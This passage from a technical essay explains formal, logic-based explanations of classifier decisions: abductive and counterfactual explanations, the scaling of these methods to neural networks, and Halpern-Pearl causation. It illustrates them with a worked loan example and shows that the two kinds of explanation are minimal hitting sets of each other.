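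A solution is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with R and together with R entails o. Every set is consistent with R, because Ana satisfies all the hypotheses. A set entails o together with R if everyone who matches Ana on the features in the set gets her result, which is the definition of a weak AXp. The subset-minimal solutions are therefore exactly the AXps.

This settles the formal question in Marques-Silva's favour. Eiter and Gottlob take the set of hypotheses as given and don't require its members to be unknown or to have any particular form. Labbaf and colleagues are right that the set is narrow here, but this is a stronger objection to the explanations themselves than to calling them abductive. Every abductive program restricts its hypotheses somehow, and Kolárik and colleagues themselves class AXps as a special case of abduction in their later survey.

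The translation depends on leaving Ana's answers out of R. If R included them, it would already entail the refusal, and the only minimal solution would be the empty set. The procedure therefore removes known facts about Ana and then treats each one as a hypothesis. This is mathematically legitimate, but it doesn't show that anyone is hypothesising.

Whether an abductive explanation is a hypothesis depends on who wants it. A neighbour who knows the lending rule and has heard that the bank refused Ana, but has never seen her form, must consider both possible answers to each question. Ignatiev and colleagues also describe this version of the problem. The consistency condition now matters because it rules out assuming that Ana both has and lacks a steady job. The minimal solutions are the same two sets as before, but for the neighbour they are hypotheses, and one of them could be false, since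 Ana might have had a good income and no job. Ana gets a justification of the decision instead, so the term "abductive" describes the calculation fairly but is misleading about what it gives her.

### Exact values that cover almost nobody

The narrowness that Labbaf and colleagues criticize is a serious limitation when features are measurements, though it does little harm when every feature is a yes-or-no question. For example, an AXp for a patient might fix age at exactly 54 and cholesterol at 239. The guarantee then doesn't cover a patient of 55, even if the classifier treats both patients alike.

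Kolárik and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny neural network that has three inputs, each between 0 and 4. For the input (1, 1, 3), one AXp is x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. Since x₂ can take any value, this explanation covers a line through the cube of possible inputs, and a line has no volume. An explanation that uses intervals, 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ x₃ ≤ 4, covers about 19% of the cube. The condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 also guarantees the class and covers half the cube. Separate limits on x₁ and x₃ cannot express this condition, because the lowest allowed value of each depends on the other.

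Labbaf and colleagues call any formula that guarantees a class a *space explanation*. They find one using *Craig interpolation*. Given two formulas, A and B, that cannot both be true, this technique produces a third, the interpolant, which follows from A, is incompatible with B, and uses only variables that A and B share. Here A states the patient's values, and B contains the encoded network, the permitted range of each feature and the claim that the network assigns some other class. The interpolant covers the patient because it follows from A, and everyone it covers gets the same classification because it is incompatible with B. The solver builds the interpolant from its proof that A and B conflict, so a single query is enough.

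This approach was tested on a network that uses 13 features to classify people as at high or low risk of a heart attack. The network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and the dataset had 303 patients. The averages below are for one of several interpolation algorithms tested. A feature counts as "freed" if the explanation no longer ties it to the patient's exact value, and "terms" are the equations and inequalities in the explanation.

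| Explanation | Features freed | Terms | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXp | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals, starting from an AXp | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The space explanations were the quickest to compute and did not fix any feature to a single value, but they were about six times as long as the AXps, and each term could involve several features. Labbaf and colleagues shortened them to an average of 6.4 terms by removing every redundant part. This increased the computation time from 0.04 to 7.95 seconds, and the procedure timed out on their larger networks.

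An explanation that frees every feature can also miss inputs that an interval explanation covers. When Labbaf and colleagues compared space explanations with interval explanations for the same patients, each covered some inputs that the other missed. Generalising an existing interval explanation is safer, because the result covers everything the original did.

The longer formula could be very useful to a medical researcher who wants to see how age and blood pressure trade off in the network's decisions. I don't expect it to help many patients, though a plot of two features at a time might.

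### Features that depend on one another

The universal quantifier ranges over every combination of values, including combinations that cannot occur. Checking only possible inputs excludes these combinations, but it can leave many explanations that repeat one another, as Cooper and Amgoud (2023) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*.

Suppose the bank counts a job as steady only if it brings a good income. This removes two of the table's eight rows, those in which an applicant has a steady job but not a good income. Both of Ana's AXps are still AXps, but "no guarantor and no good income" now matches only Ana, since anyone without a good income also lacks a steady job. "No guarantor and no steady job" is more general because it matches both Ana and the applicant who has only a good income.

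Cooper and Amgoud use this comparison to reject any explanation whose *coverage*, the set of possible inputs that match it, lies strictly inside the coverage of another sufficient set. Only the explanation about Ana's job remains. This seems the right choice, because under the new constraint the bank's rule amounts to "approve anyone with a guarantor or a steady job", and income matters only as a sign that someone has no job.

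Comparing coverage can greatly reduce the number of explanations. In one example, a classifier uses only one of 21 features, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the others are. An instance made up entirely of 1s has 184,757 minimal explanations if we only exclude impossible inputs. All but one of these consist of ten features that the classifier doesn't use. Comparing coverage leaves only the one that names the feature it uses.

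This comparison makes the computation harder. Checking whether an explanation survives it is a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as is classical abduction, so the advantage of the deletion algorithm is lost. Someone also has to supply the constraints. If the bank forgets to state that steady jobs bring good incomes, Ana's superfluous explanation comes back.

### Larger networks

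The deletion algorithm makes few queries, but each can be very hard when the classifier is a neural network. Most of the networks in this research use *ReLU* neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, and the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, put the practical limit at a few tens of ReLU neurons. Three years later, Marques-Silva saw no improvement for AXps in their original form since the first experiments in 2019. Researchers have made progress by changing either what the explanation guarantees or how the solver searches.

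Huang and Marques-Silva define a *distance-restricted* AXp, whose guarantee covers only inputs within a distance ε of the instance. In their example, a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the only ordinary AXp contains all three features, because a large enough change to any one of them alters the class. If the changes to the three features may add up to at most 1, however, x₁ is sufficient by itself, because with x₁ fixed at 1, x₂ + x₃ can't exceed 3, which is below the limit of 4.

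Each query then becomes a search for an *adversarial example*, a small change to the input that alters the classification. Researchers have built many fast tools for that search, and the deletion algorithm can use them directly. With a distance-restricted explanation, however, Ana would lose the assurance about applicants who differ from her by more than ε, and someone has to choose ε.

Even these tools often run out of time, and the explanation may then not be minimal. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) gives an example using a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. The deletion algorithm removes the first five features and keeps the sixth because the solver finds a counterexample. The solver times out on the seventh, so the algorithm has to keep that feature to be safe. It then removes the eighth and keeps the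 ninth after another timeout. The resulting set of three features is sufficient, but the seventh and ninth may be unnecessary.

De Palma and colleagues instead label the seventh feature "unknown" and let it vary during the later queries. This makes counterexamples easier to find, and the solver now finds one for the eighth feature and one for the ninth. The explanation grows to four features, but it distinguishes the three with a known counterexample from the one that remains unresolved. With this change and a faster algorithm, they produce explanations for image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of ReLU neurons. These explanations are all distance-restricted, so they are guaranteed only for inputs within a set distance of the original.

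*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the individual queries by replacing the original network with a simplified one and refining it when the simplification is too crude. The number of queries still grows with the number of features.

Space explanations avoid that growth, because they need one query however many features there are. Their weakness was depth: on the heart-attack task, the original method never finished for networks with more than four hidden layers. In September 2026 the same group published a remedy. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, first run the network on the instance and record which neurons are active, meaning that their input is positive. They can use this record in two ways:

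- *Guiding* makes the solver try the recorded state of each neuron first. The solver can still abandon it, so the problem itself does not change.
- *Fixing* holds neurons in their recorded state, which removes the need to consider both cases. The explanation then includes the extra condition that an input must put those neurons in the same state.

The extra condition keeps the explanation correct for the original network. A mixed strategy finds an adversarial example and leaves free the neurons whose state differs between that example and the instance, because those neurons are involved in the change of class.

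The experiments used networks with up to 14 hidden layers for images and up to eight for medical data, with 50 neurons in each layer. The new strategies scaled far better than the original method. They also outperformed VeriX, a leading tool for computing AXps of neural networks, on the image tasks, but VeriX was slightly faster on the heart-attack data. On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every explanation from fixing every neuron contained the corresponding one from guiding alone, although one would expect fixing neurons to shrink the region that an explanation covers. The team attributes this to the simpler constraints that fixing leaves, which interpolation can generalise more easily.

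A network with fourteen layers of 50 neurons has 700 neurons in total, which is still very small. Fixing every neuron also led to timeouts on some of the deeper image classifiers. The formulas can take up megabytes, while those from VeriX take kilobytes. The team replies that a program can turn such a formula into a picture within seconds, for instance by showing how far each pixel of a handwritten digit can darken without changing the classification. Such a picture may well be useful to an engineer, but it shows only one consequence of the explanation.

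Another way to avoid the hard queries is to check only a sample of the classifier's decisions instead of reasoning about the model. Cooper and Amgoud show that AXps can then be computed in polynomial time, even for a black-box classifier. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, give a faster algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of features times the number of sampled inputs.

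If the bank's records include nobody who had a good income and a steady job but no guarantor, then every recorded applicant without a guarantor was refused. "No guarantor" therefore becomes a complete sample-based explanation for Ana, although the loan rule would approve some people without one. Marques-Silva and colleagues call such explanations optimistic, because new data can show that they need more features but never fewer.

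Explanations computed from a sample can even contradict one another. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that labels a mouse a mammal "because it milks its young" and an eagle a non-mammal "because it lays eggs". A platypus does both, so the explanations cannot both be sufficient. AXps computed over the whole input space never conflict in this way.

### Errors in the software

All these guarantees assume that the program computing the explanations works correctly. Marques-Silva warns that publicly available logic-based explainers can contain bugs. He cites *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, a 2025 case study of the explainer PyXAI that he wrote with Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza and Alexey Ignatiev. He also mentions early work on certifying explainers.

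A finished AXp is easy to check with a different solver. One query tests whether the set is sufficient, and one more for each member tests whether that member is necessary, so Ana's explanation takes three queries. This check would catch a mistake in the deletion algorithm but not one in the encoding, since both solvers would be using the same wrong formula. To look for encoding errors, the bank could run the lending software itself on many invented applicants who have no guarantor and no steady job. If the software approved any of them, that would prove the explanation wrong.

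## Counterfactual explanations: a nearby case with a different outcome

The deletion algorithm puts one of Ana's values back when the solver finds an approved applicant who matches her on everything still fixed. Any such applicant shows how the outcome could have been different. But the solver can return any match, including someone with a guarantor and a good income when a guarantor alone would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation requires picking the relevant case from all those with a different outcome, usually the nearest one.

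### Lewis's truth condition

Lewis's comparison of possible worlds has an exact form. In the version that Ginsberg (1984), in *Counterfactuals*, gives for AI researchers, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when there is a world U such that:

- A is true in U;
- in every world at least as similar to the actual world as U is, C is true if A is.

The conditional also holds, vacuously, if A is true in no world at all.

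The definition mentions U because there may be no closest world in which A is true. For example, if A is "this person is over two metres tall", then for any height over two metres there is another that is closer to two metres. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, this cannot happen when there are only finitely many worlds. The condition then simplifies to C being true in all the closest worlds in which A is true.

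We can treat each of the loan table's eight rows as a world and measure the distance between two rows by counting the answers that differ. In the closest row where Ana has a guarantor, she has nothing else in her favor. The bank approves her there, so "with a guarantor you would have been approved" is true. The claim "with a good income you would have been approved" is false, because the bank refuses her in the closest row where she has a good income.

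The word "all" matters when several worlds tie for closest. Suppose Ana asks what would have happened if exactly one of her answers had been different. Three rows are equally close, one an approval and two refusals, so for Lewis neither "you would have been approved" nor "you would have been refused" is true. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that there is always a single closest world, which would make one of the two true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* describes a complex debate over this. I think Lewis's version is safer for explaining decisions, because a program that picked one of the tied rows arbitrarily could give Ana false hope.

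A true counterfactual can become false when we add a condition to its "if" clause, whereas an entailment still holds when we add premises. If Ben had lacked a good income, the bank would still have approved him, but if he had lacked both a good income and a guarantor, it would have refused him.

We must also decide which facts to hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) recounts Nelson Goodman's example, "If I had struck this match, it would have lit," which assumes that there was oxygen and that the match was dry. We cannot hold every other fact fixed, since one of those facts is that the match did not light. Goodman could not say which facts to keep without relying on further counterfactuals. For a classifier, an easy convention is to keep the rule and the other features fixed and recompute the decision.

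### Counterfactuals in a knowledge base

A knowledge base has no such division into features and decision. Ginsberg wanted programs to use counterfactuals for planning and diagnosis. A robot that must cross a river in a boat without oars could reason "if I had oars, I could cross" and then look for something to row with. But he thought philosophers had left similarity too vague for a program to compute.

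In the journal version of 1986, he replaced worlds with parts of the knowledge base. Let S be the stored sentences. To evaluate "if p, then q", the program finds every largest part of S that is consistent with p, meaning that no further sentence from S could be added without contradicting p. It then adds p to each part:

**"if p, then q" holds when T together with p entails q, for every largest part T of S that is consistent with p**

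Each T stands in for a closest world, because it gives up no more of S than p requires.

Suppose S contains the lending rule, Ana's three answers and the fact that the bank refused her, and p is "Ana has a guarantor". The program must drop "no guarantor". It must also drop either the refusal or the rule, since p is inconsistent with the two together. Approval follows if it drops the refusal but not if it drops the rule, so "with a guarantor Ana would have been approved" fails the test. The user therefore has to tell the program never to drop the rule.

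Ginsberg accepted that the choice of what to hold fixed depends on context. He borrowed the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of what Caesar would have done if he had been in command in Korea. Caesar would have used catapults if we hold his weapons fixed, but the atom bomb if we hold his ruthlessness fixed and let the weapons vary. In the 1984 report, the user chooses which sentences may change, and the program holds the rest fixed.

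How someone divides facts into sentences also affects the answer. Jackson (1989), in *On the Semantics of Counterfactuals*, objected that logically equivalent theories can have different counterfactual consequences. Suppose the knowledge base contains the rule and Ana's answers, and we ask what would have happened if her income had been good. If "no good income" and "no steady job" are separate sentences, the program drops only the first and concludes that the bank would still have refused her. If they form one sentence, "neither a good income nor a steady job", the program drops all of it, including the fact that she has no steady job, and cannot conclude anything about the decision.

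### Which features, which values, which case

Researchers who explain classifiers use "counterfactual" for several related things. The most basic is a set of features to change. With κ for the classifier, v for the instance and 𝔽 for the set of all inputs, a set Y of features is a *weak CXp* if

**for some x in 𝔽: xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)**

A *CXp* is a subset-minimal weak CXp. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses this definition and calls the set a "contrastive explanation". *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers call such sets "counterfactual explanations" or "necessary reasons".

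Ana has two CXps. One is {G}, because a guarantor would get her approved. The other is {I, J}, because a good income and a steady job would also get her approved, but only together. The set {G, I} is only a weak CXp, because the change in income is unnecessary.

A program can find a CXp by a deletion procedure much like the one for AXps. It starts by letting every feature vary, then fixes them at Ana's values one at a time, freeing a feature again if the decision can no longer change. It ends with {I, J} if it fixes the guarantor first and with {G} if it fixes income first.

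A *counterfactual explanation* also gives the new values. These add nothing for Ana, because each of her answers has only one alternative, but they matter when a feature has three or more values. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes a classifier that recommends where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

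| Temperature | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | beach | beach | beach |
| mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

On a freezing day, the classifier recommends the cinema to a friend who likes reading. The set {activity} is a CXp because the classifier would recommend the mountain if the friend liked skiing. It would still recommend the cinema if the friend liked climbing, so "change the activity" is poor advice, and an explanation should specify skiing.

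The *nearest counterfactual* to an instance is the closest input, under some distance, that gets a different decision. If we measure distance by the number of changed features, Ana's nearest counterfactual is the applicant with only a guarantor, at distance 1. The applicant with only a good income and a steady job is at distance 2. So {G} and {I, J} are both CXps, but only changing {G} produces the nearest counterfactual.

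Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, compare CXps with Lewis's conditional. They treat yes-or-no features, measure closeness by counting the features that differ, and prove that every CXp yields a true counterfactual: if all its features had been different, the decision would have been different. Their counterexample to the converse is a classifier that outputs 0 when two features are both true and 1 otherwise. When both are true, the counterfactual "if both had been false, the output would have been different" is correct, but changing either one is enough, so the pair is not a CXp. Likewise, Ana would have been approved with a guarantor and a good income, though {G, I} is not one of her CXps.

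When a feature has more than two values, the implication also fails in the other direction. On the freezing day, {activity} is a CXp, but "if the activity had been different, the recommendation would have been different" is false, because climbing and skiing are equally close alternatives and only skiing changes the recommendation.

A counterfactual that gives the new values can leave out the facts it depends on. To supply them, Ignatiev and colleagues propose a *conjunctive counterfactual explanation*, which has three parts: the features to change, a case that gives their new values, and a *support*, the features that must keep their current values. Together these guarantee that the decision changes, whatever values the other features take. For an applicant with only a good income, if the change is to get a steady job, the support is the income, but if it is to get a guarantor, the support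 is empty because a guarantor is enough on its own.

The features to change are the same as in a CXp, so the extra information does not require more changes. Ignatiev and colleagues tested 3,755 decisions by tree ensembles, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees, and found a median of one feature to change and seven to keep. A bare counterfactual would therefore leave out most of the conditions a person would have to meet. The median computing time was half a second.

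### What "nearby" leaves open

When we count changes, we treat getting a guarantor as no harder than getting a job. If we instead score the guarantor at 5 units of effort and income and job at 2 each, {I, J} totals 4 and becomes the nearest option. The weights determine which of Ana's two CXps is nearest, but as long as they are positive, a nearest option will always be one of the two, because any unnecessary change adds to the total.

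The count also depends on how the form divides information into fields. If the bank recorded income and job in a single "employment" field with four possible values, Ana's two routes to approval would each change one field, so they would be equally near.

In practice, the choice of distance greatly affects how many features change. Ignatiev and colleagues compared their method with one by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, run with a distance that measures the total size of the changes instead of their number. On the tree ensembles, their own method changed a median of one feature and the other changed a median of 16. They warn against using this result to rank the methods, because a distance based on total size may favour small changes to many features.

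Philosophers have not settled how to weigh different respects of similarity for ordinary counterfactuals either. Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* gives several counterexamples to Lewis's proposal for doing so.

Some nearby cases are impossible and others are out of the person's reach. Liu and Lorini remove impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man, from the set of worlds. Cases that are only out of reach can still reveal bias. In their example, a bank lends to employed people who are male or own property, and it refuses Alice, an employed woman who rents. She has two CXps, her sex and her lack of property. Buying property is her only realistic option, but the other CXp shows that the bank discriminates, so a program that hid every infeasible change from her would also hide the discrimination. Liu and Lorini prove that a decision is biased, meaning that changing only protected features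 such as sex could alter it, exactly when some CXp contains only protected features.

A change can also have side effects. Suppose a steady job would bring Ana a good income. The approved applicant with both differs from her in two answers, but Ana would only have to get the job. If we count actions instead of answers, that applicant is as near as the one with a guarantor. The table can't show this, because it records which combinations the bank approves, not how one feature affects another. We need a causal model for that, and Pearl's three-step method for evaluating counterfactuals uses one.

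Finally, many cases may be equally near. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list all the nearest counterfactuals for the same 3,755 decisions, grouping together values that the trees treat alike. In 428 cases the program had not finished after five minutes. In the others, the number of nearest cases ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19. Lewis's condition requires a conditional to hold in all the tied cases, but a loan applicant would not want to read thousands of alternatives. A program that reports only one of them has to choose it by some criterion other than nearness.

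### What no method can deliver

Amgoud and Cooper list nine properties that someone might want from a program that gives counterfactual explanations, and work out which combinations are possible. In their framework, an explanation is a set of feature values. It can list either present values whose loss would change the decision or new values that would change it.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
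| Success | Every decision gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Instances with the same decision get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | The explanation lists only values that the instance has. |
| Coreness | The explanation lists only values shared by every instance with that decision. |
| Sceptical validity | The decision changes whatever new values replace the listed ones, if all of them change and nothing else does. |
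| Novelty | The explanation lists only values that the instance lacks. |
| Strong validity | Every input with the listed values gets a different decision. |
| Weak validity | Putting the listed values into the instance changes its decision. |

Seven combinations of axioms are provably impossible, meaning that no method can satisfy all the axioms in the combination for every classifier and instance. All other combinations are possible, except those that require a method to satisfy one axiom while violating another that it logically implies.

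Two of the impossible combinations are close to contradictions. A non-empty explanation cannot contain only values that the instance has and also only values that it lacks. Giving an instance the values it already has cannot change its decision.

Three others concern explanations of a whole class, and the loan table shows why these are difficult. The approved applicants have no feature value in common, since some have a guarantor and one does not, and their incomes and jobs also vary. There is also no value that all of them lack, so we cannot explain every approval by pointing to values they all share or to values that would be new to all of them.

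The remaining two affect ordinary explanations of single decisions. Success, feasibility and sceptical validity are incompatible. On the freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the activity might change to climbing, the temperature might change to mild, or both might change, giving a mild day with skiing. The recommendation is still the cinema in each case, so losing the original activity, the original temperature or both does not guarantee a different recommendation.

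Success, novelty and strong validity are incompatible too. Suppose a lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. Both are down, so the lamp is off. Raising either switch alone would turn it on, but knowing only that this switch is up does not guarantee light, because the lamp is off when both are up. Raising both therefore leaves it off, so no set of new values guarantees a different result by itself.

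All seven combinations include success, so a method can avoid all these conflicts if it may sometimes return no explanation. Most designers have instead chosen to always return one. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce explanations that satisfy only novelty and weak validity, along with the axioms that these two imply. Following such an explanation changes the decision if everything else stays the same. For the lamp, "raise the left switch" is acceptable by this standard. Amgoud and Cooper also note that restricting explanations to features people can change may mean giving up success, for example when only being younger would help.

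The axioms don't determine what "nearest" should mean. Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method satisfies success, novelty and weak validity exactly when it ranks all sets of values and returns the top of the ranking, where sets that introduce only new values and change the decision rank above the rest. Such a ranking can be based on the number of changes or on the effort they require, and choosing between the two requires a reason from outside the theory.

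### Two sufficient reasons at once

Ben, who has all three advantages, would keep his approval if he lost any one of them. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*.

His CXps are {G, I} and {G, J}. The bank would refuse him if he lost his guarantor and either his income or his job. It would still approve him if he lost both his income and his job but kept his guarantor. The two refused cases are equally near, at distance 2. His AXps are {G} and {I, J}.

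These answers are consistent, but they group the features differently. An AXp is one complete reason for approving Ben. Each CXp combines the guarantor with one of the two features in the other reason, because a refusal requires both reasons to fail. If Ben were told that he was approved because of "your guarantor and your income", he would probably think the bank had needed both. The CXp is better phrased as a warning that he would lose the loan if he lost both.

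Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual cause*, meaning a cause of one particular outcome, that handles such cases. The definition uses structural models, which *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) describes. In a structural model, some variables get their values from outside the model, and equations compute the values of the others. To find what would happen if one of these computed variables had a different value, we replace its equation with that value and recompute the rest.

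In the simplified version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of variables with their actual values is a cause of an outcome if:

- the variables have those values and the outcome occurs;
- giving the variables some other values would prevent the outcome, possibly while we hold certain other variables at their actual values;
- no smaller part of the set meets these conditions.

If we model the loan rule as a single equation from the three features to the decision, Ben's causes are {G, I} and {G, J}, which are also his CXps. Causes and CXps match whenever the model contains only inputs and a decision, because a CXp is already defined by holding the other inputs at their actual values.

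Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version gives a different answer because it also lets us set other variables to values they did not have, provided that the supposed cause would still have produced the outcome with those values. If Ben had had no guarantor, his income would have made the difference, so his income counts as a cause by itself. His job counts for the same reason, and his guarantor counts because having one would have made the difference if he had had no job. This fits the intuition that each of his advantages counted for something, but it no longer shows that income and job work only as a pair.

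### Pre-emption

In some cases, one sufficient cause produces the outcome before another can. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. Billy throws one too, but his arrives a moment later and flies through the empty frame. The window would still have broken without Suzy's throw, yet her throw caused it to break.

Lewis's 1973 theory handles some of these cases by counting an event as a cause if a chain of events links it to the effect, with each event depending on the one before. Suppose Billy sees Suzy throw her rock and so doesn't throw his. Once her rock is in the air, the breaking of the window depends on its flight, and its flight depends on her throw, so her throw is a cause. This works only if we rule out reasoning backwards that if her rock had not been in flight, Suzy would not have thrown it and Billy would have thrown his. When both rocks are in the air, there is no such chain,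 because at every moment Billy's rock would break the window if Suzy's failed to.

Halpern and Pearl's approach handles this by adding variables for whether each rock hits the window. Billy's rock did not hit it. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the window stays whole, so her throw is a cause. No similar step makes Billy's throw a cause, since the window still breaks if we remove his throw and hold the facts about Suzy's rock fixed.

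The same thing can happen in the bank's software. Suppose the program first checks for a guarantor, approves the applicant if there is one, and otherwise checks income and job. It makes the same decision as the original rule for all eight applicants, but it never checks Ben's income or job. Now suppose we add a variable for each check that records whether it led to an approval. If we remove the guarantor while holding fixed that the second check did not lead to an approval, Ben doesn't get the loan.

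| Test | Rule as one equation | Program that stops at a guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Single features whose loss reverses the decision | none | none |
| AXps | {G}; {I, J} | {G}; {I, J} |
| CXps | {G, I}; {G, J} | {G, I}; {G, J} |
| Causes among Ben's features, 2005 definition | {G}; {I}; {J} | {G} |
| Causes among Ben's features, 2015 definition | {G, I}; {G, J} | {G} |

AXps and CXps depend only on which inputs get which decision, so they cannot differ between the two columns. Liu and Lorini set aside many disputes about causation because a classifier, as they define it, has inputs and an output with nothing in between. This is reasonable for a function, but the software that computes it does have steps in between, and an auditor who asks which of Ben's documents the bank relied on needs to know about those steps.

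Ben may not care that the causal test singles out his guarantor. The test involves supposing that he has no guarantor and that the second check still fails to approve him, which is not how the program works. If his guarantor withdrew, the program would check his income and job, and it would approve the loan.

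## How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

Ana's AXps are {G, I} and {G, J}, and her CXps are {G} and {I, J}. Someone who knows either list can work out the other without seeing the lending rule. Each AXp shares a feature with every CXp, because both AXps contain G and each contains either I or J. If we removed any feature from an AXp, it would no longer share a feature with every CXp.

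A *hitting set* of a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family. It is *minimal* if none of its proper subsets does so. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, proved that Ana's case is typical. For any decision by a classifier that we can describe in logic:

**the AXps are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps**

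The second half also holds for Ana. Her AXps are {G, I} and {G, J}. G is in both, so {G} hits both. A hitting set without G must contain both I and J. The only minimal hitting sets are therefore {G} and {I, J}, which are her two CXps.

Ben's AXps are Ana's CXps, {G} and {I, J}, and his CXps are her AXps, {G, I} and {G, J}, so the same calculation confirms the theorem for him. The lists swap because Ana has the worst answer to every question, Ben has the best, and a better answer never hurts an applicant under this rule. If lacking certain advantages guarantees that Ana is refused, then Ben would also be refused if he lost them.

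### From a contradiction to the theorem

The proof starts with a set of formulas that cannot all be true. Ana's set has five: the lending rule, "the bank approves this applicant", and her three answers. Under the rule, her answers lead to a refusal, so no applicant satisfies all five. We hold the rule and the approval fixed and treat the three answers as optional.

A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is a subset-minimal set of optional formulas that contradicts the fixed ones. A *minimal correction subset* is a subset-minimal set of optional formulas whose removal ends the contradiction. With three answers, we can try every combination:

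| Answers kept | Answers dropped | Approved applicant who fits the kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | G, I, J | any approved applicant |
| G | I, J | one with a good income and a steady job |
| I | G, J | one with a guarantor |
| J | G, I | one with a guarantor |
| G, I | J | none |
| G, J | I | none |
| I, J | G | one with only a guarantor |
| G, I, J | none | none |

If no approved applicant fits the kept answers, those answers guarantee a refusal. The minimal kept sets in those rows, {G, I} and {G, J}, are the minimal unsatisfiable subsets and therefore Ana's AXps. If an approved applicant does fit, changing the dropped answers can reverse the decision. The minimal dropped sets in those rows, {G} and {I, J}, are the minimal correction subsets and therefore her CXps. Each row shows both whether the kept answers are sufficient and whether changing the dropped ones can alter the decision,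 because a set of features is sufficient exactly when changing the others cannot alter the decision.

Suppose an AXp X and a CXp Y had no feature in common. Because Y is a CXp, we could change the features in Y so that the decision changes, while leaving everything in X fixed. But because X is an AXp, the decision would also have to stay the same, which is a contradiction. So every AXp hits every CXp.

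Conversely, suppose a set H hits every CXp but isn't sufficient. Then some input matches the instance on H and gets a different decision. The features on which this input differs from the instance all lie outside H and contain a CXp, so H doesn't hit that CXp. This contradicts the assumption, so every hitting set of the CXps is sufficient. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the CXps, and the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets. A similar argument proves the other half of the theorem. Huang and Marques-Silva sketch a proof along these lines.

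Ignatiev and colleagues took a shorter route through Reiter's theory of diagnosis. In that theory, a *conflict* is a set of components that cannot all be normal, given the design and the observations. Reiter proved in 1987 that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. In his full adder, the gates X1 and X2 cannot both be normal, because then the sum digit would be right. X1, A2 and O1 cannot all be normal either, because then the carry digit would be right. The minimal hitting sets of these two conflicts are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, which are the three diagnoses.

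To apply this to Ana, we replace "this gate is normal" with "this answer is the same as Ana's", and the faulty readings with the opposite decision. The conflicts then become AXps and the diagnoses become CXps. Diagnoses match CXps because Reiter's diagnoses are sets of assumptions to give up, just as a CXp is a set of answers to give up. The terminology is odd, though, since the explanations called "abductive" correspond to conflicts.

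### Listing both kinds together

Even an incomplete list of CXps gives some information about the AXps. If changing one feature is enough to reverse a decision, as with Ana's guarantor, every AXp must contain that feature, because an AXp includes at least one feature from each CXp.

Ignatiev and colleagues found many such features when they trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from fakes produced by a neural network. For one real "6", changing any one of a number of pixels near the edge of the image changed the classification. The fakes often had a few grey pixels at the edges, which real images seldom have, and the classifier had learned to rely on this defect. By the theorem, every AXp for that "6" includes all of those pixels, which can be established without computing an AXp.

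To list every explanation of both kinds, they adapted MARCO, an algorithm for analysing sets of requirements that cannot all be met. It repeats these steps:

1. Find a minimal hitting set of the CXps found so far that does not contain any AXp found so far. If there is none, stop.
2. Ask the solver whether this candidate guarantees the decision.
3. If it does, record it as an AXp. Otherwise, take the solver's counterexample, reduce the features in which it differs to a CXp, and record that.

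For Ana, the run might go as follows:

| Candidate | Guarantees refusal? | Counterexample | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| no features | no | applicant with only a guarantor | CXp {G} |
| {G} | no | applicant with a good income and a steady job | CXp {I, J} |
| {G, I} | yes | none | AXp {G, I} |
| {G, J} | yes | none | AXp {G, J} |

A candidate that guarantees the decision needs no further reduction, because each of its proper subsets shares no feature with at least one known CXp and so cannot guarantee the decision. When no candidates remain, both lists are complete.

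Ignatiev and colleagues ran this procedure on tree ensembles with 50 trees per class, trained on six public datasets. The figures below are averages per decision.

| Dataset | AXps | Features per AXp | CXps | Features per CXp | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 88 | 1.4 |
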